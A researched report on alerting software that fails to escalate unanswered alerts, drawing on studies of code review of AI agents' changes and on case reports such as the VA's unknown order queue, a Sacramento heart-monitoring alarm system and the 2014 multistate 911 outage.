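Wang and colleagues report that the physicist and other staff tested the program by hand, with no automated tests and no code review by an outside software engineer. Five users gave it a median usability score of 95 out of 100, compared with 32.5 for the old program, but users can find a program easy to use without having seen it fail. The researchers describe the tool as relatively low-risk and call for stricter checks on software whose errors could directly harm patients.

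### Published tools for triage and follow-up

Four PubMed searches in late 2026 found no paper that clearly describes a clinician building a triage or alerting tool by prompting an AI model. So few searches could easily have missed one, and clinicians may also use tools that they never write up.

*Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Code a Decision-Making Aid* describes a tool, coded by ChatGPT, that applies a treatment algorithm to prostate cancer cases. The paper argues that people with no coding experience could build software the same way. The tool supports a meeting at which specialists discuss each case, so it is not a test of what happens when nobody receives an alert.

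*An agentic AI- and n8n automation-powered maternal care framework* describes the closest match to the clinic's program, the pregnancy-monitoring prototype that routes cases by a priority that a model assigns. The paper calls this a "triage escalation protocol", but choosing a route by priority differs from escalating an unanswered alert.

Low-priority patients receive an email with a link to a chatbot, which already has their readings and the model's summary. If the model underestimates the urgency of a case, a patient who needs a midwife may be sent to the chatbot instead. The paper acknowledges that a clinical version would need safety rules and escalation mechanisms, particularly for incomplete or worrying data.

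*TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow* describes a 45-node workflow that checks whether patients are eligible for early cancer trials and emails an investigator when a case is ambiguous. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classifies the investigator's reply as substantive or not and turns a substantive reply into data for a fixed set of rules. The developers tested the workflow on synthetic cases.

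Sorting replies in this way can catch an investigator who writes back "I'll look at it later". If the investigator never writes back, there is no reply to classify, so the workflow also needs a timeout.

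## Studies of code review: why missing logic goes unnoticed

Even if the author, the model and the tests all miss a gap, a colleague who reviews the change before it joins the project might catch it. On platforms such as GitHub, the reviewer reads a diff, which shows the lines that a change adds and removes, with a few unchanged lines around them. Suppose that the clinic's program used to put every message in the folder, and a coding agent submits this change:

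```diff
# Constructed for illustration; not the output of any model.
 def handle_next():
     message = queue.pop(0)
-    routine_folder.append(message)
+    if message.urgent:
+        send_text(nurse_on_duty(), message.text)
+    else:
+        routine_folder.append(message)
```

A minus sign marks a removed line and a plus sign an added one. A reviewer might ask whether a long message fits in a text, or whether `nurse_on_duty()` works at weekends. The `queue.pop(0)` line is unchanged but visible, so a reviewer could also object that urgent messages have to wait their turn. No line deals with what happens after the text is sent, so a reviewer can ask about that only if they already have in mind that nurses sometimes don't respond.

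A diff shows deleted lines, so someone would probably ask why if a change removed a working timeout, but it doesn't show that a timeout was never written.

### Faults of omission

Software researchers call missing code of this kind a fault of omission. Glass (1981), in *Persistent Software Errors*, analysed problem reports from large software projects to find errors that people discovered late, for example after the software was in use. The predominant kind was omitted logic, where the code was less complex than the problem required. Glass thought the most helpful methods available might be design and code review, reading through programs by hand, and extremely rigorous testing, but he also called for better ones.

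This result covers only errors that survived for a long time, so it doesn't show how common omissions are among all errors. *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016), a survey of tools for finding faults, reports that about 30% of the real faults in one database, Defects4J, involve omitted code, and that these faults are generally difficult to locate. The tools compare which lines run in failing tests and in passing ones, and a missing line never runs in either.

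*Faults of Omission* (Marick, 2000) distinguishes omissions in coding, design and requirements. The clinic's missing timeout is a requirements omission, because the clinic never asked for one. The code matches the request, so a reviewer who checks only for that match will approve the change. If the clinic had asked for a five-minute timeout and the agent had left it out, that would be a coding omission, which a reviewer could find by comparing the code with the request.

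Reviewers also miss logic faults in general. In *An Industrial Experience Report on Retro-inspection* (2022), experts re-inspected samples of code that should already have passed review and testing. Over seven inspections they found 193 logic faults, mainly in business rules and functions. That total can include wrong lines as well as missing ones.

### How people review agents' changes

Many changes by coding agents get no recorded review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review by a person or an AI tool. AI tools alone reviewed about another 23%, so 84% had no recorded human review. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) understates the share without human review by citing it as 61.4%.

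The lack of recorded human review may not be due to the agents. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, humans took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' requests and 30.8% of the human ones. A maintainer can also read and approve a change without commenting, which the study would count as no review.

The content of people's comments differed more. In the same projects, 25.9% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% on human pull requests. Most other comments fell into a broad category that included both detailed criticism and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). Duma and colleagues sorted comments by type of interaction, not subject, so their counts don't measure how often a reviewer pointed out a missing requirement.

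*Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026) sorts 19,450 comments on 3,177 pull requests by AI agents into 12 themes. Besides correctness, reviewers mostly wrote about documentation, reorganising the code, and style, and they also raised testing and security. A reviewer's question about what happens when a text message goes unanswered could be counted under correctness, and the themes would not distinguish it from a comment about a faulty line of code.

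In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) measured how often reviewers refer to code outside the diff. Of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests, 6.5% named an existing function, file or other item outside the change. One reviewer, for example, suggested that new documentation highlight a function from a file the agent had not touched. The true share is probably higher, because the method misses many references. But these reviewers were referring to something that existed in the project, whereas the timeout is in none of the clinic's files.

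Reviewers who distrust AI-written code don't necessarily check it differently. In a survey of 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), most said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones, but they reported largely similar ways of verifying both.

### Rejected changes and later fixes

In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) sampled 600 rejected pull requests by agents and assigned a main reason to each of the 562 that were still accessible. Of these, 228 closed without any meaningful human involvement, 142 duplicated other work, and 99 failed automated builds or tests. Only 15 received the label "incomplete implementation", used when reviewers pointed out missing logic or unfinished work. Even excluding the 228 abandoned requests, that is 4.5% of the remaining 334.

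This is the only pull request study described here that counts missing logic separately, but it counts only omissions that a reviewer noticed and that were the main reason for rejection. A missing timeout that nobody noticed would more likely be in one of the 71.5% of agents' pull requests that projects accepted.

For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) inspected 353 rejected and 364 accepted pull requests by hand. They attributed 35.7% of the rejections to clear failures by the agent and 31.2% to workflow reasons such as duplication, and found no visible reason for the rest. They had no category for missing requirements.

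Among the accepted requests, 79.1% showed no sign that a reviewer had asked for revisions or corrected the code. When reviewers stepped in, they commonly dealt with missing tests, build settings or project conventions, and less with what the software did. Reviewers may notice missing tests, which are also omissions, because many projects expect every change to come with tests. Few projects are likely to have a similar expectation about unanswered alerts.

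Some omissions come to light after a project accepts the change. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed 4,505 accepted agent pull requests for 30 days and found that 4.5% needed a later fix to what they had introduced. Within the same projects, the odds of such a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for human ones, with a margin of error from 1.10 to 2.39. However, in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) compared 2,275 accepted agent requests with 2,275 human ones in popular Python projects and found that agents' changes were about as likely to introduce bugs, or less likely. Most differences were not statistically significant.

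Neither study reports omissions separately, and 30 days may be too short to reveal a missing timeout. The example clinic receives about 900 urgent messages a year, or roughly 74 in 30 days. If the nurse misses one in 100, the chance that she misses none in 30 days is 0.99⁷⁴, or nearly half. In that case, the missing timeout would cause no failures during the period.

### Whether a model can do the reviewing

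A language model could review every change, including the many that no person comments on. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty one. The models had to decide, without running the code, whether each program met its written requirement. The table shows how often two of the models were wrong on HumanEval, one of the three sets of tasks.

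| Instruction to the model | GPT-4o: correct code rejected | GPT-4o: faulty code accepted | Claude 4.5 Sonnet: correct code rejected | Claude 4.5 Sonnet: faulty code accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer yes or no | 26.2% | 2.4% | 26.2% | 2.4% |
| Also explain | 58.5% | 0% | 34.1% | 1.2% |
| Also explain and propose a fix | 73.2% | 0% | 36.0% | 0.6% |

Asking for more detail made these models accept faulty code less often but reject correct code more often. Newer models may be better calibrated.

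The researchers also classified the reasons for 4,190 wrong rejections. Nearly half were claims of faulty logic, often with no supporting example. In 14.1%, the model had added a requirement that the task did not state, which was an error for these small tasks. But the clinic's request also does not state that the program must contact someone else if the nurse does not respond, so a model that never added requirements could not find the missing timeout.

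Jin and Chen's remedy for wrong rejections shows the same conflict. When a model rejects a program and proposes a fix, their filter runs both versions on the existing tests and on extra tests based on the task description. If both versions pass and behave alike, the filter accepts the original. This reduced the average rate of wrong rejections on HumanEval across the five models from 54.8% to 16.3%. But if a model reviewing the clinic's program correctly proposed a timeout, and no test included five minutes without a response, both versions would pass and the filter would discard the objection.

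Models do better with missing logic when the requirement is written down. When they correctly rejected a program with missing logic, they identified the type of fault in their explanations 81% of the time, the highest rate for any type.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, tested omissions more directly, though with answer keys instead of code. Each key was meant to list every acceptable answer to a question, such as all the words in a given list that contain a double letter. The researchers planted errors in the keys and had models review them. The models caught wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. After allowing for false alarms on correct keys, the researchers could not rule out that the models were unable to detect the omissions.

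A wrong item is easier for reviewers to catch than a missing one because it is on the page. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) summarises the argument that reviewers can question only items they can name, so they must list everything that should be there to confirm that nothing is missing. The paper finds the same weakness in models that check AI-written clinical notes.

Models did worse at listing correct answers than at judging them. In Chen and colleagues' tests with rules such as the double-letter rule, the largest Qwen2.5 model scored 0.77 out of 1 when it judged words individually and 0.48 when it had to list all the correct ones. Letting GPT-5.1 reason first almost eliminated the difference between its scores, but the prompt in that test stated a simple rule, and no comparably simple rule generates every path that an alerting program needs.

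Omissions that involve several parts of a program may be even harder to notice. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), eight reviewing agents together caught 69.6% of security faults whose cause was in one file and 38.5% of those that spanned five or more. In about 68% of the misses, the agent had reported a problem in one of the right files, but not the actual fault. An escalation path could easily involve separate files for the queue, the text messages and the staff rota, and a reviewer might comment on the length of a message but miss that there is no second contact.

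### A question for reviewers

The clinic could add "What happens if nobody responds?" to its review form, to remind reviewers of a case the diff doesn't show. None of the pull request studies above tested such a question, but an experiment with requirements documents gives some support for guiding reviewers towards omissions.

In *An Efficient Approach for Reviewing Security-Related Aspects in Agile Requirements Specifications* (2020), inspectors looked for defects that the researchers had planted in security requirements for web applications. One group used an approach meant to reveal security matters missing from the documents, and another used an existing reading technique called PBR Black Hat. The table shows the average share of each kind of defect that inspectors found.

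| Defect | New approach | PBR Black Hat |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 92.4% | 32.2% |
| Inconsistency | 60.5% | 54.8% |
| Ambiguity | 45.2% | 29.5% |
| Incorrect fact | 42.6% | 31.0% |

Omissions were about as hard to find as incorrect facts with the existing technique, but were the easiest kind of defect to find with the new approach. The size of that gain may not carry over to code or to a single question on a form. Inspectors who had only a high-level list of security requirements did worse than either group, finding 23% on average, so a vague prompt such as "consider reliability" may achieve little.

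The question would also appear on changes it doesn't apply to. Suppose the clinic's project receives 200 changes a year, and ten of them notify someone or assign work. If the form asks the question every time, reviewers will write "not applicable" 190 times and may eventually do so without thinking. A simple search could limit the question to changes that call `send_text`. The question would still appear for appointment reminders, which need no response, and the search would miss a change that puts urgent cases on a screen instead of texting anyone.

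### A hazard analysis and a list of required paths

A review question comes after someone has written the code. In a hazard analysis, the people responsible go through the planned steps beforehand, ask how each could fail and whom that would harm, and decide what the program must do. For the clinic, part of the result might look like this:

| Step | Possible failure | Harm | Required path |
|---|---|---|---|
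| Label the message | The classifier gives no usable answer | An urgent message goes to the folder | Text staff about it as unclear |
| Text the nurse | She does not respond | A patient with chest pain waits | Contact the next person after 5 minutes |
| Text the physician, the last contact | The physician does not respond | The patient thinks that help is coming | Tell the patient and give the emergency number |
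| Check for timeouts | The program has stopped | Nobody receives any alerts | A monitor on another machine alerts someone |

An analysis of how the work could fail can reveal a missing requirement because it starts from the work instead of the wording of the request. At least one of the people doing the analysis should have been on call. Onagh and Nayebi's template experiment gives indirect support for doing it before prompting. The analysis takes staff time, and its table could grow to dozens of unlikely failures, so the clinic could limit it to failures that might leave an urgent patient waiting.

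Reviewers can also check the code against the last column. For each required path, the author names the lines that implement it and the test that runs it. If nobody wrote the timeout, its entry stays empty, and the reviewer can object that the code omits a required path.

A model could do part of this check. It would only have to judge whether the code contains each listed path, which Chen and colleagues' results suggest is easier than thinking of the paths itself. But it could still raise many false alarms. If it wrongly reported each path as missing 26% of the time, the lowest rate for GPT-4o in Jin and Chen's table, and the errors were independent, a correct program with four required paths would trigger at least one false alarm in about 70% of reviews.

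Jin and Chen suggest requiring a model to cite the exact requirement and give a concrete example of the failure. For the timeout, the example could be "text sent at 9:00, no response by 9:05, no second text". A programmer can run that sequence with a simulated clock to check whether the objection is right.

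## Case report: medical orders sent to a queue nobody watched

On 24 October 2020, a hospital in Spokane, Washington, became the first in the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) to use a new electronic health record system. By June 2021, the system had failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders for tests, appointments and other care. Nothing indicates that AI wrote this software. Customers of its supplier, Cerner, were discussing the same problem on a help forum in 2014, years before language models could write such programs. The case is relevant because investigators traced what happened to patients after the software sent undeliverable orders to a queue that nobody checked.

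The main account is *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events of Patient Harm* (2022), by the VA Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog.

### How an order disappeared

A doctor who wanted a patient to come back entered an order and chose a clinic from a drop-down list. Cerner had to link each kind of order to the locations that could carry it out, but the list also showed locations with no such link. If the doctor chose one of those, the system accepted the order and showed it as successful. It then stored the order in an "unknown queue" instead of sending it to the clinic.

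VA's older system, VistA, checked orders before accepting them. An expert told the inspectors that VistA warned clinicians when an order was invalid and did not let them sign it.

```
Constructed from the report's description; not the code of either system.

New system:
  The clinician chooses a location and signs the order
  Show the order as accepted
  If the location matches the order:  deliver it
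  Else:                               put it in the unknown queue

Older system:
  The clinician fills in the order
  If the order is invalid:  warn the clinician and refuse the signature
  Else:                     accept the signature and deliver the order
```

Cerner designed the queue as a fallback to hold undeliverable orders until someone corrected them. Hospital staff did not know about the queue and could not open it, so the orders were not handed over to them. A VA official compared the design to a post office that hides undeliverable mail behind a bush instead of returning it. The inspectors do not describe any time limit after which someone would be alerted to an old order.

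Doctors saw the same confirmation whether or not the clinic had received the order, so the system gave them no reason to suspect a fault. The audits described earlier found that some AI-written code also reports success after a failure.

### Finding and correcting the fault

The first warning came four days after the launch, when some patients asked about radiology appointments that nobody had scheduled. That day, a technician told Cerner about a lost order, and the next day Cerner's service desk found more than 2,000 others. Patients can catch a lost order this way only if they expect an appointment and are well enough to ask about it.

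Until March 2022, hospital staff depended on a Cerner employee to send them a daily list of the orders in the queue. They then had to cancel each order and re-enter it with a matching location. The corrections to the software came slowly.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 October 2020 | A technician reports the first lost order |
| June 2021 | A VA official proposes removing the unmatched locations from the list |
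| September 2021 | Cerner finishes removing them |
| February 2022 | Cerner adds an alert for clinicians who choose an unmatched location |
| 11 March 2022 | VA staff can list the orders in the queue themselves |
| 16 May 2022 | Inspectors find 206 orders in the queue |
| 23 June 2022 | Inspectors find 522 orders, across six medical centres |

The inspectors made the last count on the morning of a meeting with VA leaders. At the meeting, the head of the record programme said that work on the queue was complete and that it held 28 orders on average. These figures may conflict less than they seem to, because a VA memo gives 28 as the average for Spokane alone in May. The memo also says that Spokane had five orders in the queue on the day of the meeting. If the counts are comparable, the other five medical centres had more than 500. Spokane had spent 20 months learning to watch the queue, and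 the others had started using the system later.

The fault also continued after the report. Case (2022) told Congress in *Statement of Deputy Inspector General David Case* that hundreds of orders were still in the queue that July. Cerner's leaders had confirmed the week before that the software needed further updates.

### What happened to the patients

VA clinicians reviewed 1,286 orders from the queue and identified 149 adverse events. They graded each event by the effect of the delay.

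| Level of harm | Events | VA's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 2 | A permanent decrease in the body's functioning, disfigurement, or a need for surgery or inpatient care |
| Moderate | 52 | A longer hospital stay or a higher level of care |
| Minor | 95 | No injury, longer stay or higher level of care |

One of the two major events involved a homeless veteran in their sixties who had depression and had recently screened positive for suicide risk. A psychiatrist restarted the patient's antidepressants and ordered a follow-up appointment in four weeks. The order went to the unknown queue, and nobody scheduled the appointment. Six weeks after the first visit, the patient called a crisis line from a park and described a plan to use a razor. Emergency services took the patient to a hospital, which admitted them to its psychiatric unit.

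Nobody can know whether the missed appointment would have prevented this. The patient had denied suicidal thoughts at the first visit, but the appointment would have given a psychiatrist a chance to notice a change two weeks before the call.

A patient in the moderate group needed new compression stockings for swollen legs. The order for a fitting went to the queue in December 2020, and in late May the patient came to urgent care with worse swelling.

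The minor events were not necessarily trivial. In March 2021, a doctor ordered diabetes education and treatment for a patient whose diabetes was uncontrolled, and the appointment took place 14 months later, after another order. The inspectors found in the patient's record a new diagnosis, from April 2022, of chronic kidney disease caused by diabetes. They do not attribute the disease to the delay, but VA's reviewers could not have taken the diagnosis into account, because their data date from February 2022.

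About one in nine of the 1,286 reviewed orders led to an adverse event, but that rate may not apply to all 11,000. The report does not explain how VA chose which orders to review, and the inspectors did not independently check VA's data. The individual cases are stronger evidence than the rate because each connects a specific order to a specific patient.

The fault also used up staff time. The clinical review took more than 450 hours, and a hospital manager estimated that staff spent another 597 hours completing the work. Monitoring the queue took a further 165 hours between November 2021 and early May 2022.

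### The department's objections

VA's deputy secretary, Donald Remy, accepted both of the report's recommendations but disputed much of the rest. He wrote that orders mainly go unfilled because of human error, such as data entry mistakes. The inspectors replied that the system had offered clinicians invalid choices and accepted them. The 1,286 reviewed orders came from 273 clinicians, so a fault in the list's design is a more likely explanation than carelessness.

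Remy also called the queue an ordinary failsafe and blamed VA and Cerner for failing to monitor it. The inspectors agreed that it worked as intended but said its design had led to harm. The two sides disagreed more sharply about whether VA had known of the queue. After seeing a draft of the report, Cerner supplied documents stating that a VA leader had approved it in January 2020. That leader and their supervisor both told the inspectors they had not known of it before the launch, and officials could not produce the email that supposedly recorded the approval. Even if someone did approve it, the notice that Remy said had informed clinicians went out in September 2021, eleven months after the launch.

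His objection to the total is stronger. Of the undelivered orders, 8,531 were for radiology and 2,512 were for other care. Remy argued that the radiology orders did not belong in the count, because they were for patients who could walk in without an appointment. The inspectors answered that radiology staff had to deal with each order to make sure the patient received care. But they also reported that radiology staff with a certain level of access could find these orders in a "virtual room". The figure of 11,000 is therefore a fair count of undelivered orders, but it probably overstates how many nobody at the hospital could see. The count of 149 does not depend on this argument, because reviewers judged harm case by case.

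Remy also wanted a comparison with unfilled orders in VistA, the older system. The inspectors refused because VistA does not send signed but invalid orders to a queue. VistA therefore could not delay orders in this way, but patients can wait too long for other reasons. The patient with swollen legs first asked for stockings in late September 2020, and nobody had scheduled the fitting when Spokane changed systems a month later. Without a comparison, the report cannot show how much the new system added to the total delay.

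Hospital leaders in the region strongly opposed removing the queue, which they had come to find useful. Their objection is reasonable, because an undeliverable order has to go somewhere. The inspectors thought VA could keep the queue and make it safer. VA had already begun assigning one person and two backups at each new hospital to check it, a handover the original design lacked.

On 28 September 2022, the VA Office of Inspector General closed its recommendation to review why Cerner had not told VA about the queue, and recorded the recommendation as not implemented. On 13 February 2023, it closed the other recommendation, to evaluate the queue and the process for clearing it, as implemented.

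VA stopped installing the system at new hospitals in 2023 and resumed in Michigan in April 2026, according to *After three-year hiatus, VA to resume rollout of new electronic medical records system* (Military Times, 2026). By November, 19 sites were using it. *VA Deputy Says EHRM Is Working and Back on Track* (MeriTalk, 2026) reports that the current deputy secretary, Paul Lawrence, said the 2026 launches had caused no critical patient safety issues and that VA now watches order queues more closely. *Congress Grills Oracle Over VA Health Record Costs and Patient Safety* (MeriTalk, 2026) reports that an executive of Oracle, which bought Cerner in 2022, told Congress the company had not traced any incident after those launches to the system, although some reviews were still open. These assurances come from the system's operator and supplier, and another unannounced count of the queue would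 test them better.

Coverage of the record system sometimes gives a much larger figure. The Spokesman-Review's *Leaders of VA health record program tell lawmakers system is on track* (2025) cites internal VA data that link the system to more than 4,600 cases of harm, including six deaths. That total covers every kind of problem with the system, so it doesn't measure harm from the queue alone.

### The same queue in military hospitals

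The US Defense Department uses the same Cerner product, and VA's report prompted the department's inspector general to look for the same problem. The resulting *Audit of the DoD's Controls over the Processing of Patient Orders* (2025) found that 347,918 scheduling requests had gone to the military's unknown queue between January 2021 and December 2023. The system did not alert clinicians, and the agency that runs the hospitals did not require anyone to check the queue. Clinicians at the two hospitals the auditors visited did not know the queue existed.

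The auditors nevertheless found no patient who had missed care because of it. They randomly sampled 110 of the two hospitals' 2,676 requests. In 93 cases the patient had received the care, and in 13 the patient or staff had cancelled the request. The other four patients had gone to outside facilities, and the auditors could not verify whether they had received care. Clinicians explained that the order stayed in the patient's chart even when the scheduling request went to the unwatched queue, and the auditors confirmed this for all 110 requests.

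This result is more reassuring than VA's, but VA's reviewers checked whether a delay had harmed the patient, whereas the military auditors checked whether the patient had received the care. The veteran who waited 14 months for a diabetes appointment would apparently have counted as having received care under the military audit's standard. The audit does not report how long the 93 patients waited. Some of the 13 cancellations happened because a patient failed to schedule an appointment, and that could happen if the request never reached the scheduling staff.

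The sample is also too small to rule out rare failures. If 2.8% of the requests at the two hospitals, or about 75, had led to missed care, a random sample of 106 would still include none of them about one time in twenty. The auditors did not extend their results even to all requests at these two hospitals, because the agency could not confirm that its data on the queue were complete. The agency had also recommended one of the two hospitals.

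Neither investigation shows how common such queues are in other software. The VA inspectors examined this one because staff had already identified it as a serious risk, and their report led to the military audit. Investigators also cannot count lost orders that a hospital never notices. Cerner's leaders told the VA inspectors that all its customers have the queue and monitor it, so the same software may do little harm where someone is assigned to check the queue.

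The DoD Office of Inspector General recommended checking the queue at least once a quarter and alerting clinicians before an order is misrouted. The agency agreed to the first recommendation in principle but offered only to retrain staff in how to list the queue's contents. For the second, it promised to look into an alert that would still let the clinician sign the order, because it said blocking the signature could delay tests. The Inspector General judged both responses inadequate and left the recommendations unresolved when it published the audit in July 2025. A search in late 2026 found no later status for either.

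A quarterly check might catch a wrongly configured clinic, but it is too slow to protect a patient who needs urgent care. The veteran in Spokane called the crisis line six weeks after the psychiatrist's order. An alert when the psychiatrist signed the order would have given them a chance to select the correct clinic immediately.

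## Case reports: alarms that were sent and not acted on

VA's unknown queue alerted nobody to its lost orders. Software can also raise an alarm and pass it on to several people without getting a response. This happened at a hospital in Sacramento, California, and in the network that carries US emergency calls. Both systems were in use before language models could write such software.

### A red alert on four phones

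In November and December 2018, inspectors checked the Sacramento hospital against federal standards. The hospital had two 24-bed units for patients who needed continuous heart monitoring, such as people recovering from a stroke. A box attached to each patient sent the heart signal to a central display. When the display raised an alarm, linking software sent a text message to the nurse's phone.

The hospital's policy designated the central display as the primary alert, and the software's supplier had described its product to regulators as a secondary alert. But several years earlier the hospital had stopped employing technicians to watch the display, so nurses relied on their phones.

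The software had an escalation path. If a nurse did not accept a red alert, the most serious kind, within 30 seconds, the alert also went to an assistant nurse manager and a charge nurse, who supports the other nurses on the unit. On 27 November, the morning the inspectors arrived, neither of them responded.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:07 | A 79-year-old stroke patient's heart rate falls to 39 beats a minute for six seconds |
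| 9:08 | The system sends a red alert, which reaches four phones within 30 seconds |
| 9:20 | Her nurse finishes caring for another patient, finds the alert and checks on her |
| 10:38 | The nurse's phone records that the nurse has accepted the alert |

The alert went to the patient's nurse, the charge nurse, the assistant manager and a phone that nobody was using. The charge nurse and the assistant manager neither saw nor heard it. The patient did not need rescue, but the hospital's medical director for quality told the inspectors that the delay was too long.

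The log recorded all four deliveries, so a manager who checked only deliveries would conclude that the system had worked. The acceptance time makes the response look slower than it was, because the nurse went to the patient after 12 minutes but accepted the alarm only after 90. The clinic's log could overstate the response time in the same way if a nurse called a patient before pressing "I have this".

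### A death five months earlier

On 23 June 2018, the hospital admitted a 68-year-old man with signs of a heart attack. At 6:05 the next morning, the system alerted his nurse to a high heart rate. Nineteen seconds later it sent a second alert for a more dangerous rate, and 56 seconds after that it sent a third for a fatal rhythm. Staff called a hospital-wide emergency at 6:09. Nurses had begun rescue measures by the time the emergency team arrived at 6:10, but the man died.

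The hospital reviewed the case as a potentially preventable delay and listed several possible system failures, including unreliable escalation, complicated phones and too many alerts. The inspectors said the death was potentially related to weaknesses in the alarm system, but they did not claim that a faster response would have saved the patient.

### Whether anyone was free to respond

The inspectors found that the units lacked a reliable and timely supervisory response to escalated alerts. They reviewed staffing sheets for 34 days. On 22 of those days, one assistant manager covered both units, which were on separate floors, for at least one shift. On 19 days, at least one shift had no charge nurse. The night-shift sheets dated 24 June, the day the man died, listed one assistant manager for both units and no charge nurse.

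Assistant managers also moved patients and attended meetings elsewhere at 8:30 and 9:00. The policy required them to hand their phone to another qualified nurse when they left the unit, but they said they usually took it with them. The hospital never audited whether they answered escalated alerts.

These findings support the idea that escalation code achieves little if nobody is free to respond. But staffing can't explain every missed alert, because the phones were unreliable too. Staff said that a phone sounded an alert only when it showed the home screen, and that any key pressed in a pocket could change the screen. Alerts also stacked up until the nurse cleared them, so one patient's frequent minor alarms could delay another patient's critical alarm, a smaller version of the clinic's first-in-first-out problem.

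Some phones stayed silent even on the home screen. In a test on 3 December, an alert for a very slow heart rate reached the charge nurse's phone without sound or vibration, and the testers could not reproduce the fault. So even an extra supervisor with no other duties might have missed the alert on 27 November.

After complaints, the hospital sometimes assigned a technician to watch the central display for a while. Complaints fell, then returned after the technician left. This suggests that a person at the display could make up for unreliable phones, although the hospital kept no data on these periods. Regional managers refused the chief nurse's request for a permanent watcher, replying, "you have successfully been able to work without one, so no."

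The hospital's parent company had simulated the new software in another city, but nobody tried it on site under a normal workload before the launch in August 2017. When nurses later reported missed alerts, engineers tested the phones and usually concluded that they worked as intended. Like the clinic's two-message test, these checks did not cover what happens when a nurse is busy.

Nurses also filed 44 union forms about the alarm system between January and August 2018. The forms went to unit managers, who did not forward them to the risk department. The department had received only ten reports through a separate channel in 18 months, and its director said that so few "didn't trend" as a safety issue.

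### Emergency calls that reached nobody

On the night of 9 April 2014, a routing centre in Englewood, Colorado, stopped connecting many calls to 911, the US emergency number. The main account is *April 2014 Multistate 911 Outage* (2014), a report by the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator.

Intrado, the company that ran the centre, used software that numbered every call it sent over an older type of phone line. The counter reached its limit at 11:54 p.m. Pacific time. IEEE Spectrum, quoting the Washington Post, puts that limit at 40 million. The software then stopped assigning lines, and calls to emergency centres that used those lines failed.

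The first alarm came an hour later, at 12:54 a.m. The monitoring software ranked it "low level", a default setting that Intrado's administrator had accepted. The system grouped the thousands of minor alarms that followed into a summary, and Intrado's staff did not realise how serious the problem was. The low ranking also kept the software from switching calls automatically to Intrado's backup centre in Miami. Staff made the switch by hand at about 6:00 a.m., and service returned almost immediately.

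CenturyLink, the phone company that held Washington State's 911 contract, says it notified Intrado of the problem at 12:58 a.m. The FCC found that Intrado did not understand the scale of the problem until around 2:00 a.m. Even then, both companies spent hours pursuing a mistaken link to a separate outage in Oregon. A system that stopped escalating once someone acknowledged an alarm would not have helped with that mistake.

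An outage affecting 81 emergency centres in seven states prevented more than 6,600 calls from getting through. The centres served counties with a combined population of about 11.3 million. Nobody appears to have died as a result. The missed calls reportedly included ones about a heart attack, an overdose and an intruder breaking into a home (FCC, 2015).

Another company detected the failure without knowing about the counter. TeleCommunication Systems gave Comcast, an internet phone provider, instructions for routing its customers' 911 calls. Normally, the emergency centre that received a call asked for the caller's location. On 10 April, far fewer of these requests arrived than usual, which triggered an alarm. The company told Comcast at 2:45 a.m., and they rerouted Comcast's calls. That was nearly three hours after the outage began, but still well before Intrado's repair.

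Intrado later added a similar check, which raises an alarm based on the percentage of calls that succeed over 15 minutes. It also raised the counter's limit, updated its alarm instructions to require immediate escalation to an on-call technician, and made the system reroute individual calls that fail. The FCC concluded that Intrado's main changes would most likely have prevented this outage.

A percentage works for a network with thousands of calls, but the example clinic receives an urgent message only about once every two hours. Most 15-minute periods would contain none, so the clinic needs a separate timeout for each message.

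In April 2015, CenturyLink agreed to pay $16 million and Intrado $1.4 million. Verizon had settled for $3.4 million the month before. The settlements required the companies to identify risks to 911 service, detect outages, notify emergency centres promptly, restore service without delay and keep the centres' contact details up to date. During the outage, one county had reported that many of CenturyLink's warning emails went to wrong addresses, and officials in three counties had waited on hold for half an hour when they called the company.

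The FCC (2021) later announced that Intrado would pay $1.75 million to settle an investigation into another outage, on 28 September 2020. The agency had investigated whether Intrado failed to deliver 911 calls and to notify emergency centres in time.

### Test results with a three-day limit

Slower escalation can work for less urgent cases. At the Mater Mothers' Hospital in Brisbane, Australia, software records when a clinician acknowledges a test result. If nobody has acknowledged it after three days, the system sends an email or pager alert each further day, starting with a designated doctor in the clinical unit.

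Between August 2011 and August 2012, clinicians acknowledged all 27,354 inpatient results. They acknowledged half of the laboratory results within about 18 hours and half of the imaging results within 42 hours, but the slowest acknowledgement took 38 days. The system still satisfied the rule that someone eventually acknowledges every result, although reminders could have gone out in that time. A rule with a deadline shorter than 38 days would have counted that delay as a failure.

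*Does health information technology improve acknowledgement of radiology results* compares periods before and after a hospital required clinicians to acknowledge scan results electronically for discharged emergency patients. Clinicians acknowledged 71.6% of 553 abnormal results before the change and all 702 afterwards. The rise to 100% is hard to explain without the new system, though other changes at the hospital could have contributed.

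An acknowledgement still doesn't prove that anyone treated the patient. In Brisbane, doctors acknowledged imaging results a median of one minute after first opening them. That may be enough time to read a normal scan, but it doesn't show what the doctor did next.

AHRQ PSNet, the patient-safety website of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes a case in which a message reached a nurse but nobody took responsibility for it. Infection-control staff told the nurse about an elderly patient's positive test for *C. difficile*, a gut infection. She assumed the physician who had ordered the test would check the result, and the patient went three days without treatment. An "I have this" button would at least have required the nurse to decide whether the case was hers.

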